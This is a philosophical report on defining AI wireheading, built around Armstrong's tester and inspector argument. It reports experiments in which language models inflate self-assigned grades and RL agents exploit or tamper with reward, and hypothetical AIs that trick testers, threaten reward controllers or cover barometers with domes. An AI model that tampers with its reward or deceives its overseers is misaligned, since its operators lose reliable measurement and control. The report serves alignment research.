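# Can wireheading be defined without reference to the intended goal?

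## What wireheading means for people and for machines

A person, animal or machine wireheads when it takes control of the measurement of its success instead of achieving what the measurement is meant to track. The word comes from science fiction, where it describes people who run an electric current into the pleasure centres of their own brains. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) adopted it for systems that take control of their own reward signal. These researchers agree on the rough idea but not on the exact definition, and they disagree most about whether it has to mention what somebody wanted the agent to achieve. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, argued in *Defining AI wireheading* (2019) that wireheading exists only relative to some desired goal. Others have tried to define it without mentioning goals, either by where the agent intervenes or by a loss of accuracy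 in the measurement.

### The rats and the word

The experiments behind the word "wireheading" began in the early 1950s, when James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, tried to stimulate a sleep-control area in the midbrain of rats. In one rat the electrode landed elsewhere, and that rat kept returning to the corner of the box where it had received a shock. Olds and Peter Milner, a graduate student who taught him how to implant electrodes, let rats press a lever to stimulate their own brains. They published the discovery in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954).

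In Olds's own account, reprinted at length in *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999), the first rat at the lever pressed it about once every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the current after half an hour, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. The researchers also put a rat deprived of food for 24 hours on a T-shaped platform with mash in both arms and the electric stimulus halfway along the right one. The rat learned to go to the halfway point and stopped there every time, without ever going on to the mash.

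Later measurements were more extreme. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes a rat that pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate. Without current, rats in the same kind of box pressed about five times an hour or less after the first hour. Well-fed rats would cross a grid that shocked their feet to reach the next brain stimulus, and they put up with more pain than hungry rats did for food. But rats with electrodes in certain forebrain areas slowed down a good deal over a full day.

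Popular accounts often add that the rats pressed until they died of hunger or thirst, and *What is wireheading*, an introduction from the website AISafety.info, repeats this. But The Next Web (2021) reports that no rat died in the original experiments, and that later experiments had produced the apparent evidence that the pleasure could kill.

People have had such buttons too. *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, by the physiologist José Delgado, describes a man with narcolepsy who had a small device for seventeen weeks that let him stimulate several points in his brain and counted how often he chose each one. He most often chose a point in the septal region. Stimulating it made him feel good, but often also impatient and anxious. It also greatly relieved his narcolepsy, so a doctor could fairly call the button a treatment.

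Larry Niven depicted a human wirehead in "The Organleggers", a story published in the magazine *Galaxy* in January 1969 and later retitled "Death by Ecstasy" (SF Encyclopedia, *Organlegging*). Its detective comes to a locked apartment where a friend has apparently starved to death, with a device plugged into his head that fed current to the pleasure centre. The problem had reached AI theory by 2001, when the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the earliest discussion cited in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026).

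The match with the rat is very close for an AI agent that learns from reward. Hibbard (2013) draws the comparison in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. The rat pushed a lever that sent current to the reward centre of its brain. In a thought experiment that Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau published in 2011, an agent can raise the reward it sees by using a "delusion box", a device that alters what the agent observes. They showed that an agent that learns from reward will choose to use it. Agents without a reward signal have nothing that corresponds exactly to the wire, though Hibbard thinks the delusion box is a natural way to extend the idea to them. One difference is that the rat did not rewire anything. Olds and Milner implanted the electrode, and the lever worked as they had built it to.

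### Reward and the channel that carries it

The AI in Hibbard's comparison learns by reinforcement. A reinforcement learning agent acts in an environment, and after each action it receives an observation and a number called the reward signal. By trial and error, it adjusts its policy, the way it chooses actions, to collect more reward over the long run. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, gives the example of a household robot that gains reward for bringing a mug nearer to the sink and loses some for breaking it. Theorists often reason about an idealised reward-maximising agent, whose only objective is the sum of the reward signals it receives.

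The rest of this report uses an example from Armstrong's post, in which an AI controls the weather and gets a reward for increasing air pressure. Suppose a weather office runs the AI and wants higher pressure in the open atmosphere over the whole country. That is the intended goal, which is what the people whose standard applies want to bring about. The office cannot feed the atmosphere itself into a program, so it sets up barometers and bases the reward on their average reading. The average is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal.

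A measurement channel connects the air to the reward. It includes the barometers, the wires that carry their signals, the code that averages them, the counter that stores the result, and any person who decides what goes on the wire. The number the channel produces is the readout. The measured quantity is the feature of the world that the readout should reflect, which here is the pressure of the open atmosphere.

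A readout tracks a quantity when it varies with that quantity as it should. For example, the average barometer reading across a country tracks the pressure if it rises by ten units when the pressure does, but not if the barometers stick at their highest mark. The phrase "as it should" will cause problems, because someone has to specify how a barometer should behave.

An agent can go wrong even when its readout is perfectly accurate. A Goodhart failure, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, occurs when pursuing a proxy stops serving the goal it stood for. Dharna and colleagues give the popular form of his law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart originally wrote that statistical regularities tend to collapse under pressure, and *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) applies this to the regularity that links reward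 with getting the task done. In a 2021 competition on the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels killing monsters and made no progress towards the amulet that a player has to retrieve to win. The score counted their kills correctly but no longer indicated progress in the game.

The weather AI could fail in the same way. Suppose the office wanted high pressure only because it tends to bring dry weather for the harvest. An AI that filled the atmosphere with carbon dioxide would raise the pressure and leave every barometer accurate, but it might not help the harvest. Armstrong discusses the carbon dioxide case and does not call it wireheading.

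### Gaming and tampering

In all the cases he does call wireheading, the AI manipulates the channel. It could rewrite its reward counter, alter the wire that feeds it, or threaten the people who decide what goes on the wire. It could seize the world's barometers and set them to high pressure, or build a small dome around each one and pump in extra air.

Tom Everitt, another AI safety researcher, has moved away from the word "wireheading" and sorts the cases differently. His broad category is reward hacking, in which the reward the agent observes differs from the true reward, meaning its actual performance on the task. In one kind of hacking, reward gaming, the agent exploits a flaw in the reward's specification but leaves the process that computes the reward intact. In reward tampering, the agent changes that process or its inputs. Everitt divides tampering further by what the agent interferes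 with.

Suppose the office's code rewards an AI for every rise in the average reading and subtracts nothing when the average falls. If the AI repeatedly lets the pressure fall and pumps it back up, it is gaming its reward. Real agents have done much the same. Dharna and colleagues describe agents in a benchmark built on the strategy game StarCraft II that earned reward for damaging enemy units, some of which had regenerating shields. The agents learned to let the shields recover so that they could damage them again. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent circled a lagoon, hit the same three targets each time they reappeared, caught fire repeatedly, and scored on average 20 percent more than human players. In both games, the software computed the score exactly as its designers had written it.

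An agent that maximises reward has a motive to tamper whenever tampering yields more reward than working. Africa and Ting prove a simple version of this. Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. Suppose also that seizing the barometers yields 1 in every situation, while honest weather control yields at most 0.6. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor γ, which is below 1. An agent that always tampers collects 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). An agent that works honestly for one step and then receives the maximum reward at every later step gets at most 0.6 + γ/(1 − γ). Tampering from the start therefore yields at least 0.4 more, whatever the value of γ. The proof is sound, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions that the agent can always tamper and that tampering never fails.

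Africa and Ting then tested the prediction by training two small language models on three tasks. In one condition, the model graded its own answer and received the grade as its reward. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles in this condition, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. Its accuracy was about 0.20 when the reward was an outside score. The reward explains only part of the inflation, because models whose self-grades did not affect their reward still overrated their summaries by about 0.55, compared with about 0.92 when the grade was the reward. Accuracy here means a ROUGE score, which measures overlap with a reference summary, so it is also a proxy for the quality of a summary.

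Recent papers also disagree about where wireheading stops and other reward hacking starts. Africa and Ting define wireheading as reward hacking in which the agent tampers with the observation channel. Dharna and colleagues treat reward hacking as another name for specification gaming, and divide it into cases where the reward signal is flawed and cases where the learning environment is underspecified. They admit that the boundary is fuzzy, and they sometimes classify a case by how it was fixed. For example, some StarCraft agents learned to run out of the area in which they had control, so that the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them. The researchers fixed this by changing the rules at the edge of the area, so Dharna and colleagues count it as a weakness of the environment. If the researchers had instead penalised the agents for leaving, the same behaviour would have been classed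 as hacking the reward function.

The case of a robot hand is even harder to classify. Human judges watched the robot from a single viewpoint, and its reward depended on whether they thought it was grasping an object. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Africa and Ting list this as reward hacking, as opposed to wireheading, and Dharna and colleagues put it among the exploited reward functions. Yet the camera and the judges are the measurement channel, and the robot was controlling the picture that reached the judges. The researchers' fix also changed the picture, by adding visual cues so that the judges could estimate depth.

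### Three questions

Part of the difficulty is that arguments about wireheading tend to run three questions together.

It seems that we can say a stuck barometer's readout has stopped tracking the pressure without mentioning a goal. A laboratory can test the barometer against a better one and hold no view on whether the pressure ought to rise. The case of the domes is harder. A barometer under a dome gives the correct pressure of the air around it, and its reading is wrong only as a measure of the open atmosphere. So something has to settle which air the reading was about. Naming the measured quantity, which is not the same as naming a goal, may be enough.

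A barometer that rusts and sticks at a high reading has stopped tracking air pressure, but this is not wireheading, which requires at least an agent that brought the reading about. Armstrong and his opponents disagree about whether it also requires that the agent failed to achieve something it was supposed to achieve.

The data alone may not settle either question. The weather AI's log holds only readings and rewards, and the log from a country under high pressure may match, number for number, the log from a country full of small domes. A second instrument helps, as it did in a 2002 experiment that Dharna and colleagues retell. Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a circuit that was supposed to produce a steady wave. One circuit earned a near-perfect score, but on an oscilloscope its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The researchers found that it was a radio receiver,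 picking up waves from nearby computers that were stable enough over the two-millisecond sampling period to score well. The oscilloscope showed that the score had stopped tracking stability, but Bird and Layzell already knew that a radio was the wrong thing to build because they had asked for an oscillator.

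## The argument that wireheading exists only relative to a goal

In a one-page post of 30 January 2019, *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, Armstrong argued that wireheading exists only relative to a goal. He based his argument on a comparison in which the system stays the same and only the goal changes, as if Bird and Layzell had ended up with exactly the same radio but had asked for something else.

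### The tester and the inspector

Armstrong imagines that the builders of an AI have invited someone to help test it. The tester should press a button if the AI seems to be behaving well, and the AI's reward depends entirely on whether he presses it. The AI tricks him into pressing it, which looks like a clear case of wireheading.

Now suppose the person with the button is a meddlesome government inspector. The builders want him to press it so that he will leave their research alone. The AI tricks him in the same way, and the builders get what they wanted. Armstrong says this is not wireheading.

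He explains the difference by what the builders want. With the tester, the button press was only a proxy for good behavior, but with the inspector they want the press itself, so an AI that secures it is simply being efficient. He concludes that there is no natural category of wireheading, "only wireheading relative to some desired ideal goal". He suspects that work on other safety problems, such as limiting an AI's side effects, also depends on knowing what people want.

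The argument is short enough to write out in full:

1. The AI's software and behaviour are the same in both stories.
2. The AI wireheads in the tester story and does not wirehead in the inspector story.
3. If software and behaviour settled whether an AI wireheads, the verdict would be the same in both stories.
4. Therefore, software and behaviour do not settle whether an AI wireheads.

The argument is valid. Premise 3 only spells out what "settle" means. Premise 1 is true by stipulation, although we have to assume that the same trick works on both testers and inspectors. So whether the argument is sound depends almost entirely on premise 2.

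If premise 2 is true, it rules out every definition that someone could apply just by reading the AI's code and a log of what it did. For example, the definition "an AI wireheads when it deceives the person who controls its reward" fits both stories equally well. But a defender of this definition can reject premise 2 and say that the AI wireheaded both times, and that the second set of builders were glad it did. Armstrong offers no argument against this reply. He relies on readers to share his verdict, and many probably will for the inspector story as he tells it.

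His conclusion also doesn't follow from step 4. Step 4 is that something besides software and behaviour matters, while the conclusion is that this something is a goal. The inference needs a further premise, that the stories differ in no relevant way except in what the builders want, and this isn't true of the stories as they stand.

### A cleaner pair

The builders invited the tester and gave him the button to find out how the AI behaves. A government presumably sent the inspector. So the stories also differ in who the visitor is, why he is there and what the button is for. A critic could accept both verdicts and attribute the difference to the button's history, without mentioning what the builders want now.

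We can remove these differences. Suppose a builder who works alone invites a tester on Monday, explains the button to him and switches on the AI. She wants an honest test. That night she realises that a bad report could hold up her project for a year. In one version of the story, she decides she still wants the honest test, and in the other, she decides she would rather he pressed the button and went home. She tells nobody and changes nothing. On Tuesday the AI tricks the tester into pressing the button. Only her wish differs between the two versions, since the AI, the button, the tester and everything anyone has said to him are the same.

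On Armstrong's account, the AI wireheads in the first version and not in the second. This is much harder to accept than his verdict on the inspector. The AI seems to have cheated on the test both times, and the builder seems merely to have stopped minding in the second version. A pupil who copies the answers has cheated even if the teacher privately hoped that the whole class would pass. Moreover, the AI would have tricked the tester whatever the builder wanted, so if it served her in the second version, it did so by luck.

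Still, Armstrong's verdict has some merit. People usually use "wireheading" to name a fault, and it is odd to fault a system for doing what its only owner wanted.

If the critic defines wireheading by the button's original purpose, the definition still depends on a goal, just an earlier one. The builder installed the button on Monday to get an honest test, so by that standard the AI wireheads in both versions. But suppose that in one version she had secretly wanted the visitor gone from the start, and had still invited him and explained the button in the same way. The button's original purpose would then differ between the two versions only because her wishes did. To avoid goals altogether, the critic needs an account of the button's function that doesn't depend on anyone's wishes.

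So the gap after step 4 is less serious than it first appeared. If the verdicts differ in the cleaned-up pair, it is hard to see what could explain the difference except the builder's wish. Premise 2 is the weak point, because it is no longer obvious that the verdicts differ once the two stories share a history.

Even if they do, a definition has to mention the measurement as well as the goal. An AI that sits idle all day also fails its builder, but nobody would call that wireheading. Armstrong's later post, *Defining AI wireheading*, includes the measurement and makes the same point as the inspector story with a different example. If an AI competes with another for the highest score in a game, and its builders really want the score, then the score no longer stands in for anything else.

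### What the button press has stopped tracking

There is another way to resist premise 2. The tester was supposed to press the button if the AI behaved well, but he pressed it because the AI tricked him. The press therefore no longer tracked good behaviour, and this seems true whatever the builder hoped for. If wireheading is that loss of tracking, it happened in both cases.

The objection has a point, but Armstrong's example makes it hard to see, because what counts as "good behaviour" depends on the goal it is judged against. If it means doing what the builders want, then tricking the inspector was good behaviour, and the press tracked it correctly. The word "seems" causes another difficulty, because the tester was told to press if the AI *seems* to be behaving well, and an AI that fools him completely does seem to be.

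Suppose the tester should press the button once the AI has packed twenty boxes. The AI shows him a doctored video, and he presses the button although the boxes are empty. The press no longer tracks packed boxes. Anyone can confirm this by looking inside the boxes, and they will be empty whether the builder wanted them packed or only wanted the tester to leave.

In both versions, the press has lost its connection with the boxes, but in only one has the AI failed someone who wanted the boxes packed. Armstrong reserves the word "wireheading" for cases in which someone's goal goes unmet, whereas his critic applies it whenever an agent breaks the connection. The disagreement is partly about a word, but the broken connection and the unmet goal also matter for different purposes. An engineer who takes over the button needs to know that a press no longer indicates anything about the boxes, even if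 the previous owner never cared about them. Someone deciding whether the AI has served its owner needs to know what the owner wanted.

Armstrong could ask why we should look at the boxes at all. If the visitor always goes home after pressing, the press tracks his departure perfectly. We say it has "stopped tracking" only because we have already chosen boxes as the measured quantity, and people usually choose a quantity because somebody cares about it. People do usually choose that way, but it doesn't follow that they have to. A written instruction to press at twenty boxes names a quantity, and the person who wrote it may not have wanted any boxes packed.

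### The replies to the post

Gordon Seidoh Worley extended the argument in a comment on Armstrong's post. He wrote that if wireheading depends on who is judging, so does every other Goodhart failure. This seems right, because a measure is a proxy only if there is a goal it stands for. The NetHack agents that killed monsters near the entrance failed if the goal was to get the amulet, but not if it was only to score points.

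Worley's extension creates a problem for anyone who wants to keep the word "wireheading". If all Goodhart failures are relative to a goal, that can't be what distinguishes wireheading from the others. Another commenter, Dagon, accepted this and called "wirehead" a shorthand for Goodhart's law. But then we lose the distinction between collecting points by killing monsters and collecting them by rewriting the score counter. Armstrong, replying to a third commenter, suggested that wireheading might be a subset of Goodhart failures. That would preserve the distinction if someone can say what defines the subset.

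The third commenter, avturchin, had proposed a way to do so. On his proposal, an agent wireheads when it modifies itself to gain direct access to its reward function and sets the function to its maximum, so that the outside world no longer affects the function. An engineer can test much of this without asking what anyone wants. For example, to check whether the weather AI has fixed its reward counter at the maximum, the engineer can let the air pressure fall and see whether the counter moves.

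Armstrong answered that the proposal must also assume that we do not actually desire a maximal reward, because the reward function is part of the world, just as the AI is. A builder could want the counter to be at its maximum, just as she could want a lamp to be on. avturchin replied that this was what he had meant.

He may have conceded too quickly. The agent has modified itself, and its reward no longer depends on the world, whether or not anyone wanted this. We need the extra assumption only if we have already decided that wireheading must be a failure for somebody, which is the point in dispute.

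The extra assumption also has an awkward consequence. Suppose researchers build an agent in order to watch it seize its own reward, and it does. A maximal reward is what they desired, so by Armstrong's assumption the agent has not wireheaded. The natural way out is to distinguish the task they set the agent from their reason for setting it. The agent wireheads relative to the task but not relative to the purpose of the experiment. We therefore have to say which of the builders' goals we mean when we ask whether they got what they wanted.

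Avturchin's criterion is also too narrow. An AI that tricks a tester or builds domes over barometers has not modified itself. Dagon objected that even the original use of the word doesn't fit, since Niven was writing about direct stimulation of the brain as an addictive pleasure. Olds's rats don't fit either, because they hadn't rewired anything.

Worley also wrote that, to a heroin addict, taking the drug feels like getting what you want. He argued that it looks like wireheading only to someone who judges by another standard, such as evolution's. Armstrong mostly agreed, but pointed out that addicts may at other moments prefer not to have heroin. He called himself an addict of much more minor things, such as the news, and said he had done things he knew he didn't want to do, whether before, during or after doing them. If that is possible, a person can wirehead by his own standard, without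 an outside judge.

### The comparison with agency

Everitt asked whether Armstrong's claim was analogous to the "stance-dependency" of agents and intelligence, and Armstrong said that it was, to some extent. The question alludes to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several ways of predicting what a thing will do. We can work from its physics, or we can assume that it will behave as its designers intended. We can also treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly, which Dennett called adopting the intentional stance. According to *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an online summary of his view, Dennett held that really having beliefs is nothing more than being a system whose behavior this strategy reliably predicts.

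Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned a version of this into a calculation. Their observer compares two families of hypotheses about a system. In one family, the system is a device that follows rules for turning inputs into outputs, and in the other, it is an agent that pursues some goal. The observer starts with equal odds for the two families, then calculates how probable the observed behaviour is under each. If that probability is 0.03 under the agent family and 0.01 under the device family, the probability that the system is an agent is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.01), or 75 percent. An observer with different background knowledge could reach another figure from the same behaviour.

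Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argued that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a frame of reference, which includes a decision about what counts as having a goal. They give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. We could say that this is its goal, in which case it never fails. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to future work.

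The broken thermostat resembles the AI in the inspector story, since each looks faulty by one goal and perfect by another. But Dennett and Armstrong use goals differently. We adopt Dennett's intentional stance because it helps us predict what a system will do. In the button stories, the AI does the same thing both times, and knowing what the builders want doesn't help an observer predict its behaviour. Their goal serves only as a standard for judging what the AI did. Someone who takes the intentional stance also attributes goals to the system itself, whereas Armstrong is talking about the goals of those who built it. So one could accept everything Dennett wrote about agency and still think that the AI wireheaded in both stories.

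### Relative, but not a matter of opinion

Armstrong's two stories differ in what the builders want, and nobody's opinion of the AI plays any part. His argument therefore doesn't support his title's suggestion that whether an AI wireheads depends on who is looking at it.

Suppose the weather AI has put a dome over every barometer, and everyone at the weather office sees the high readings and mistakenly believes the AI has succeeded. On Armstrong's account, the AI has still wireheaded, because the office wanted high pressure in the open atmosphere and didn't get it.

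The same holds for other judgements that depend on a standard. A set of notes on J. L. Mackie's *Ethics* gives diving championships and flower shows as examples. People choose the standards for a diving competition and could have chosen others. But once the standards are definite enough, whether a diver has met them is an objective matter.

Saul Kripke discussed a closer parallel in a 1984 lecture on what it means for a machine to malfunction, which Burgess (2016) explains in *Kripke on Functionalism*. Suppose we define "nultiplication" as an operation that gives the ordinary product for numbers below some limit N, and zero otherwise. Kripke uses an astronomically large N, but let N be 1,000. A machine that gives zero for 1,000 times 2 is malfunctioning if its program is multiplication, and working correctly if its program is nultiplication. So "this machine is malfunctioning" is incomplete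 until we specify which program the machine is supposed to follow. Burgess notes that the completed statement arguably does express a physical property of the machine. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, adds that relative to a strange enough program, even a machine with a stuck gear could be doing exactly what it should. Whether the gear is stuck is still an objective fact.

We can treat wireheading in the same way, and read "the AI wireheads" as short for "the AI wireheads relative to goal G". Once we fix G, the two button stories get the same verdict. The trick is wireheading in both stories relative to the goal of finding out how the AI behaves, and in neither relative to the goal of getting the visitor to leave. The stories differ only in which of these goals the builders have, which is an ordinary fact that the builders could report or lie about.

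A goal can be vague. People may argue much longer over whether an AI "behaved well" than over whether the average pressure rose by ten units. This vagueness is a different problem from wireheading being relative to a goal, and the remedy is to state the goal more exactly.

A harder problem is deciding which goal to use. Burgess points out that knowing how a machine does relative to each of two programs doesn't help if we can't say which one it is supposed to be running. We can ask the people who designed a calculator, but Kripke's worry was about brains, which have no designer to ask. Most AI systems also have designers we can ask, so Armstrong's relativity is fairly harmless for them. The rats and the heroin addicts are more like Kripke's brains. Worley's appeal to evolution supplies a standard for the addicts, but Burgess would deny that evolution has purposes of this kind. On his view,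 a Darwinian can say that the heart moves blood around the body, but not that this is what the heart is for.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that Abel and colleagues' view makes agency a property of perspective instead of a property of the system. One could make the same objection to Armstrong's view of wireheading, and he would have to grant that nobody can tell whether an AI wireheads by examining the AI alone. But wireheading could still be real, because a relation between a system and a goal can be just as real as a property of the system.

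Dennett himself did not conclude that what is relative is merely in the eye of the beholder. In *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991), he argued that a pattern in some data is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every item, whether or not anyone can find that description. Creatures with other senses or interests might notice real patterns that we miss.

This bears on the first half of Armstrong's conclusion, that wireheading is not a natural category. His two stories show at most that there is no such category among facts about software and behaviour. There might still be a natural category of systems that take control of a measurement instead of achieving the goal behind it, whatever that goal is. That category would be natural if this behaviour had similar causes and similar remedies across many different goals, but we can't learn whether it does from two stories about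 a button.

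## Armstrong's definition and the claim that wireheading is always a failure of alignment

In November 2019, Armstrong returned to the question with more cases and a definition in *Defining AI wireheading*. He asked whether the word describes a distinct kind of behaviour, even if some cases are borderline. On his definition, an agent wireheads relative to a goal G if, "instead of moving towards G, it manipulates some narrow measurement channel" that people intend as a measure of G, and the channel no longer measures G afterwards. He wanted a definition broader than those based on causal diagrams, which specify the channel in advance, and narrower than a 2012 definition based on true and substitute utility, which covers nearly every Goodhart failure.

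### Where the goal enters

In the weather example, G is higher pressure in the open atmosphere. Armstrong's definition refers to the goal most plainly in the words "instead of moving towards G". If an AI puts barometers under glass, we need to know G to say that it is working on the wrong thing.

The goal also determines what counts as the channel. Armstrong asks whether we can usefully describe some feature of the set-up as a narrow channel for measuring G, rather than listing the parts that count. The feature could be a counter, a wire or somebody's word. The barometers count because the office put them up to measure the pressure, so a barometer in a stranger's kitchen wouldn't count even if the AI smashed it.

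*Environmental goals*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes a similar range of cases. In its example, an AI is meant to put an apricot on a plate and gets its reward through a button. The AI could fool the human observer with fake apricots, seize the button, change how a press of the button reaches its senses, or take over the sensory channel that carries the reward. The article treats all of these as one problem, in which the AI learns to pursue a certain percept rather than the apricot that people intended.

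Armstrong's definition refers to the goal in two other conditions. The channel must fail to measure G after the manipulation, as a barometer does under a dome. The channel must also be narrow, by which Armstrong means that it is in some sense much smaller than the property it measures.

In three of these four places, we could replace the goal with a measured quantity, such as "the pressure of the open atmosphere". The barometers are there to measure that pressure, they stop measuring it, and they are much smaller than the atmosphere. All this could be true whether the office wants the pressure to rise, fall or stay the same. Only "instead of moving towards G" requires us to know which. Without those words, we have a definition of taking over a measurement that requires somebody to have chosen a quantity to measure, but doesn't require anybody to have wanted a particular result. Armstrong's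 claim about alignment therefore depends on that phrase.

### From the counter to the carbon dioxide

The clear cases fit Armstrong's definition. Once the AI has rewritten the few bits of memory that hold the reward counter, the number depends on the AI and not on the air. If the AI threatens the people who decide what goes on the wire, their reports are the channel, and they now report whatever keeps them safe. The small domes also fit, as does an example from a commenter on Armstrong's post, in which the AI destroys all the barometers except one and drops that one into the core of Jupiter. Its reading might be correct for Jupiter, but that isn't what the office wanted to know.

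Filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide is a failure only if the goal is the harvest. Given that goal, the AI has also ruined a measure, because high pressure no longer indicates dry weather when the air is full of carbon dioxide. Every part of Armstrong's definition seems to apply except "narrow". Armstrong excludes the case as not narrow, because the AI has changed the world on the same scale as its goal and hasn't merely changed a measurement.

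He treats teaching to the test in much the same way. A school that drills its pupils for an exam is pursuing a proxy, and its pupils may end up with a narrower education. But teachers would use drilling, training and memorising anyway, so except in extreme cases the school hasn't gained control of a narrow channel, as it would have by altering the answer sheets.

### How narrow is narrow?

Armstrong uses the domes to show that borderline cases must exist. Building small domes around the barometers is clearly wireheading, and building one around the whole planet clearly isn't, but we can imagine the small domes growing until they merge.

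Suppose the AI raises the pressure in every dome by ten units and leaves the air outside as it was, and let f be the fraction of the atmosphere under domes. The barometers are all inside, so they show a rise of ten, but the true average rise is 10f. Almost none of the measured rise is real when the domes are tiny, half of it is real when they cover half the atmosphere, and all of it is real when they have merged. The real share grows gradually with the domes, so there is no size at which the AI suddenly stops wireheading.

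One commenter objected that this gradual transition is an illusion, because no reasonably simple objective would lead an agent to build medium-sized domes. An AI that cares only about readings would presumably stop at the smallest domes that work, while one that cares about the atmosphere would try to control all of it. A slight change in the objective could move an agent from one extreme to the other.

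This doesn't refute Armstrong, who only needs medium-sized domes to be possible, since a definition has to classify them whatever the builder's motives. Less odd motives can also produce them. Suppose an AI gives equal weight to the readings and to the real average pressure, and incurs a penalty of 10f² for covering a fraction f of the atmosphere. Small domes over all the barometers incur almost no penalty and raise the readings by the full ten units, which are worth 5 at half weight. The real average pressure rises by 10f, which is worth 5f. The AI therefore maximises 5 + 5f − 10f², which is greatest when f is 1/4. It covers a quarter of the atmosphere, so the real average pressure rises by 2.5 units while the readings rise by 10.

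The commenter's observation is still useful, because the size of the domes is evidence, though not proof, of what the AI is after. If the office had put a barometer on every square metre of the country, even an AI that cared only about readings would have to raise the pressure nearly everywhere. How narrow a channel is depends on how people built it, and they can sometimes make it so wide that the easiest way to control the readout is to do the intended task.

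So far "narrow" has meant physically small, but Arbital's apricot example is a problem for that reading. A plastic apricot takes up as much of the plate as a real one, so if the channel is the patch of plate that the observer looks at, it is no smaller than the thing he is checking for. Yet fooling him with plastic fruit seems to be the same trick as fooling the office with domes or the tester into pressing his button.

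We might instead call a channel narrow when it checks only a few of the features that matter. The observer checks colour and shape but not taste, so this definition covers the plastic apricot. But pressure is only one feature of the weather among many, so by this standard it is a narrow measure of good weather, and filling the sky with carbon dioxide to raise it starts to look like wireheading too. I doubt that one sense of "narrow" can cover the plastic apricot and also give Armstrong the verdict he wants on the carbon dioxide.

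His discussion of games relies on the second sense. He thinks the boat that circled the lagoon in CoastRunners was probably not wireheading, because the game's world contains little besides going around and hitting targets, and the boat was supposed to do those things. He would be more willing to call it wireheading if an agent earned a high score by going in circles in a corner of SimCity, because the score there represents many activities, such as building a city and balancing its taxes against its amenities, and circling is a small part of them.

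There is a simpler reason to exclude both games. Armstrong's definition implies that the channel measured G until the agent interfered. But according to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), CoastRunners rewarded players for hitting targets along the route rather than directly for progress round the course, and the targets' layout allowed a high score without finishing. The boat exploited a measure that was faulty from the start, which Everitt calls reward gaming. The same would be true of an agent circling in SimCity. By leaning towards "wireheading" for SimCity, Armstrong blurs the line between exploiting a measure and taking control of it.

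### Wireheading among the Goodhart failures

In January Armstrong had suggested that wireheading might be a subset of Goodhart failures. In the later post he asserts that it is, because a wireheading agent maximises a proxy instead of the intended objective. But not every Goodhart failure is wireheading, as the carbon dioxide and the drilled pupils show. A commenter added the example of an AI trained to raise air pressure. Because thicker air blocks more cosmic radiation, the AI might learn to care about shielding the Earth from radiation and end up enclosing the planet in an iron shell, pursuing the wrong goal without tampering with a barometer.

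Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises. In regressional cases, the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated, as when a basketball team picks players by height alone. In extremal cases, hard optimisation pushes the world outside the range in which the correlation held, as in the carbon dioxide example. The domes fit the causal mechanism, in which intervening on the proxy may leave the goal unaffected, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains. For example, moving a barometer's needle does not change the air pressure it measures.

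The domes also fit the adversarial mechanism, at least as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes it, in which an AI "actively manipulates the proxy". That paper predicted such behaviour only from models more powerful than those it studied, but the small language models that Africa and Ting trained could inflate their reward simply by writing down a higher grade. So wireheading doesn't match any one of the four mechanisms, because it involves both an agent that carries out the manipulation and a causal reason why the manipulation doesn't help. Armstrong also requires the channel to be narrow.

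### Cheating and succeeding

Armstrong writes that wireheading is always a failure of some implicit or explicit goal, and thus that every example is a failure of value alignment. An obvious way to test "always" is to look for an agent that both inflates its readout and achieves the goal.

The weather AI could both raise the real pressure by ten units and set the barometers to show thirty. Africa and Ting saw something similar when they let Mistral-7B grade its own answers to single-digit sums. The model inflated its grades but still got about three quarters of the sums right. Africa and Ting concluded that wireheading and learning the task are "not mutually exclusive", although they write in their abstract that wireheading agents manipulate the measurement "rather than optimizing the task".

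Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, studied a case in which the best strategy is to wirehead and also complete the task. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. It gets a reward for finishing and further rewards for relieving three artificial needs, which grow with every step. Metoyer gave it an extra action that resets all three needs to zero. Relief can earn the agent at most 0.75 per attempt, however often it uses the reset. On each of 200 sampled layouts, at least one route that solved the task earned more than that. On a simplified grid, the best policy used the reset once or twice and then went on to the goal. When the needs grew slowly, using the reset earned only 0.012 more than solving the task without it.

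Trained agents did far worse than this. With the reset available, 2 of 80 training runs solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. But when Metoyer penalized each reset by 0.1, all 20 runs solved it, though in 7 of them the agent still averaged at least one reset per attempt.

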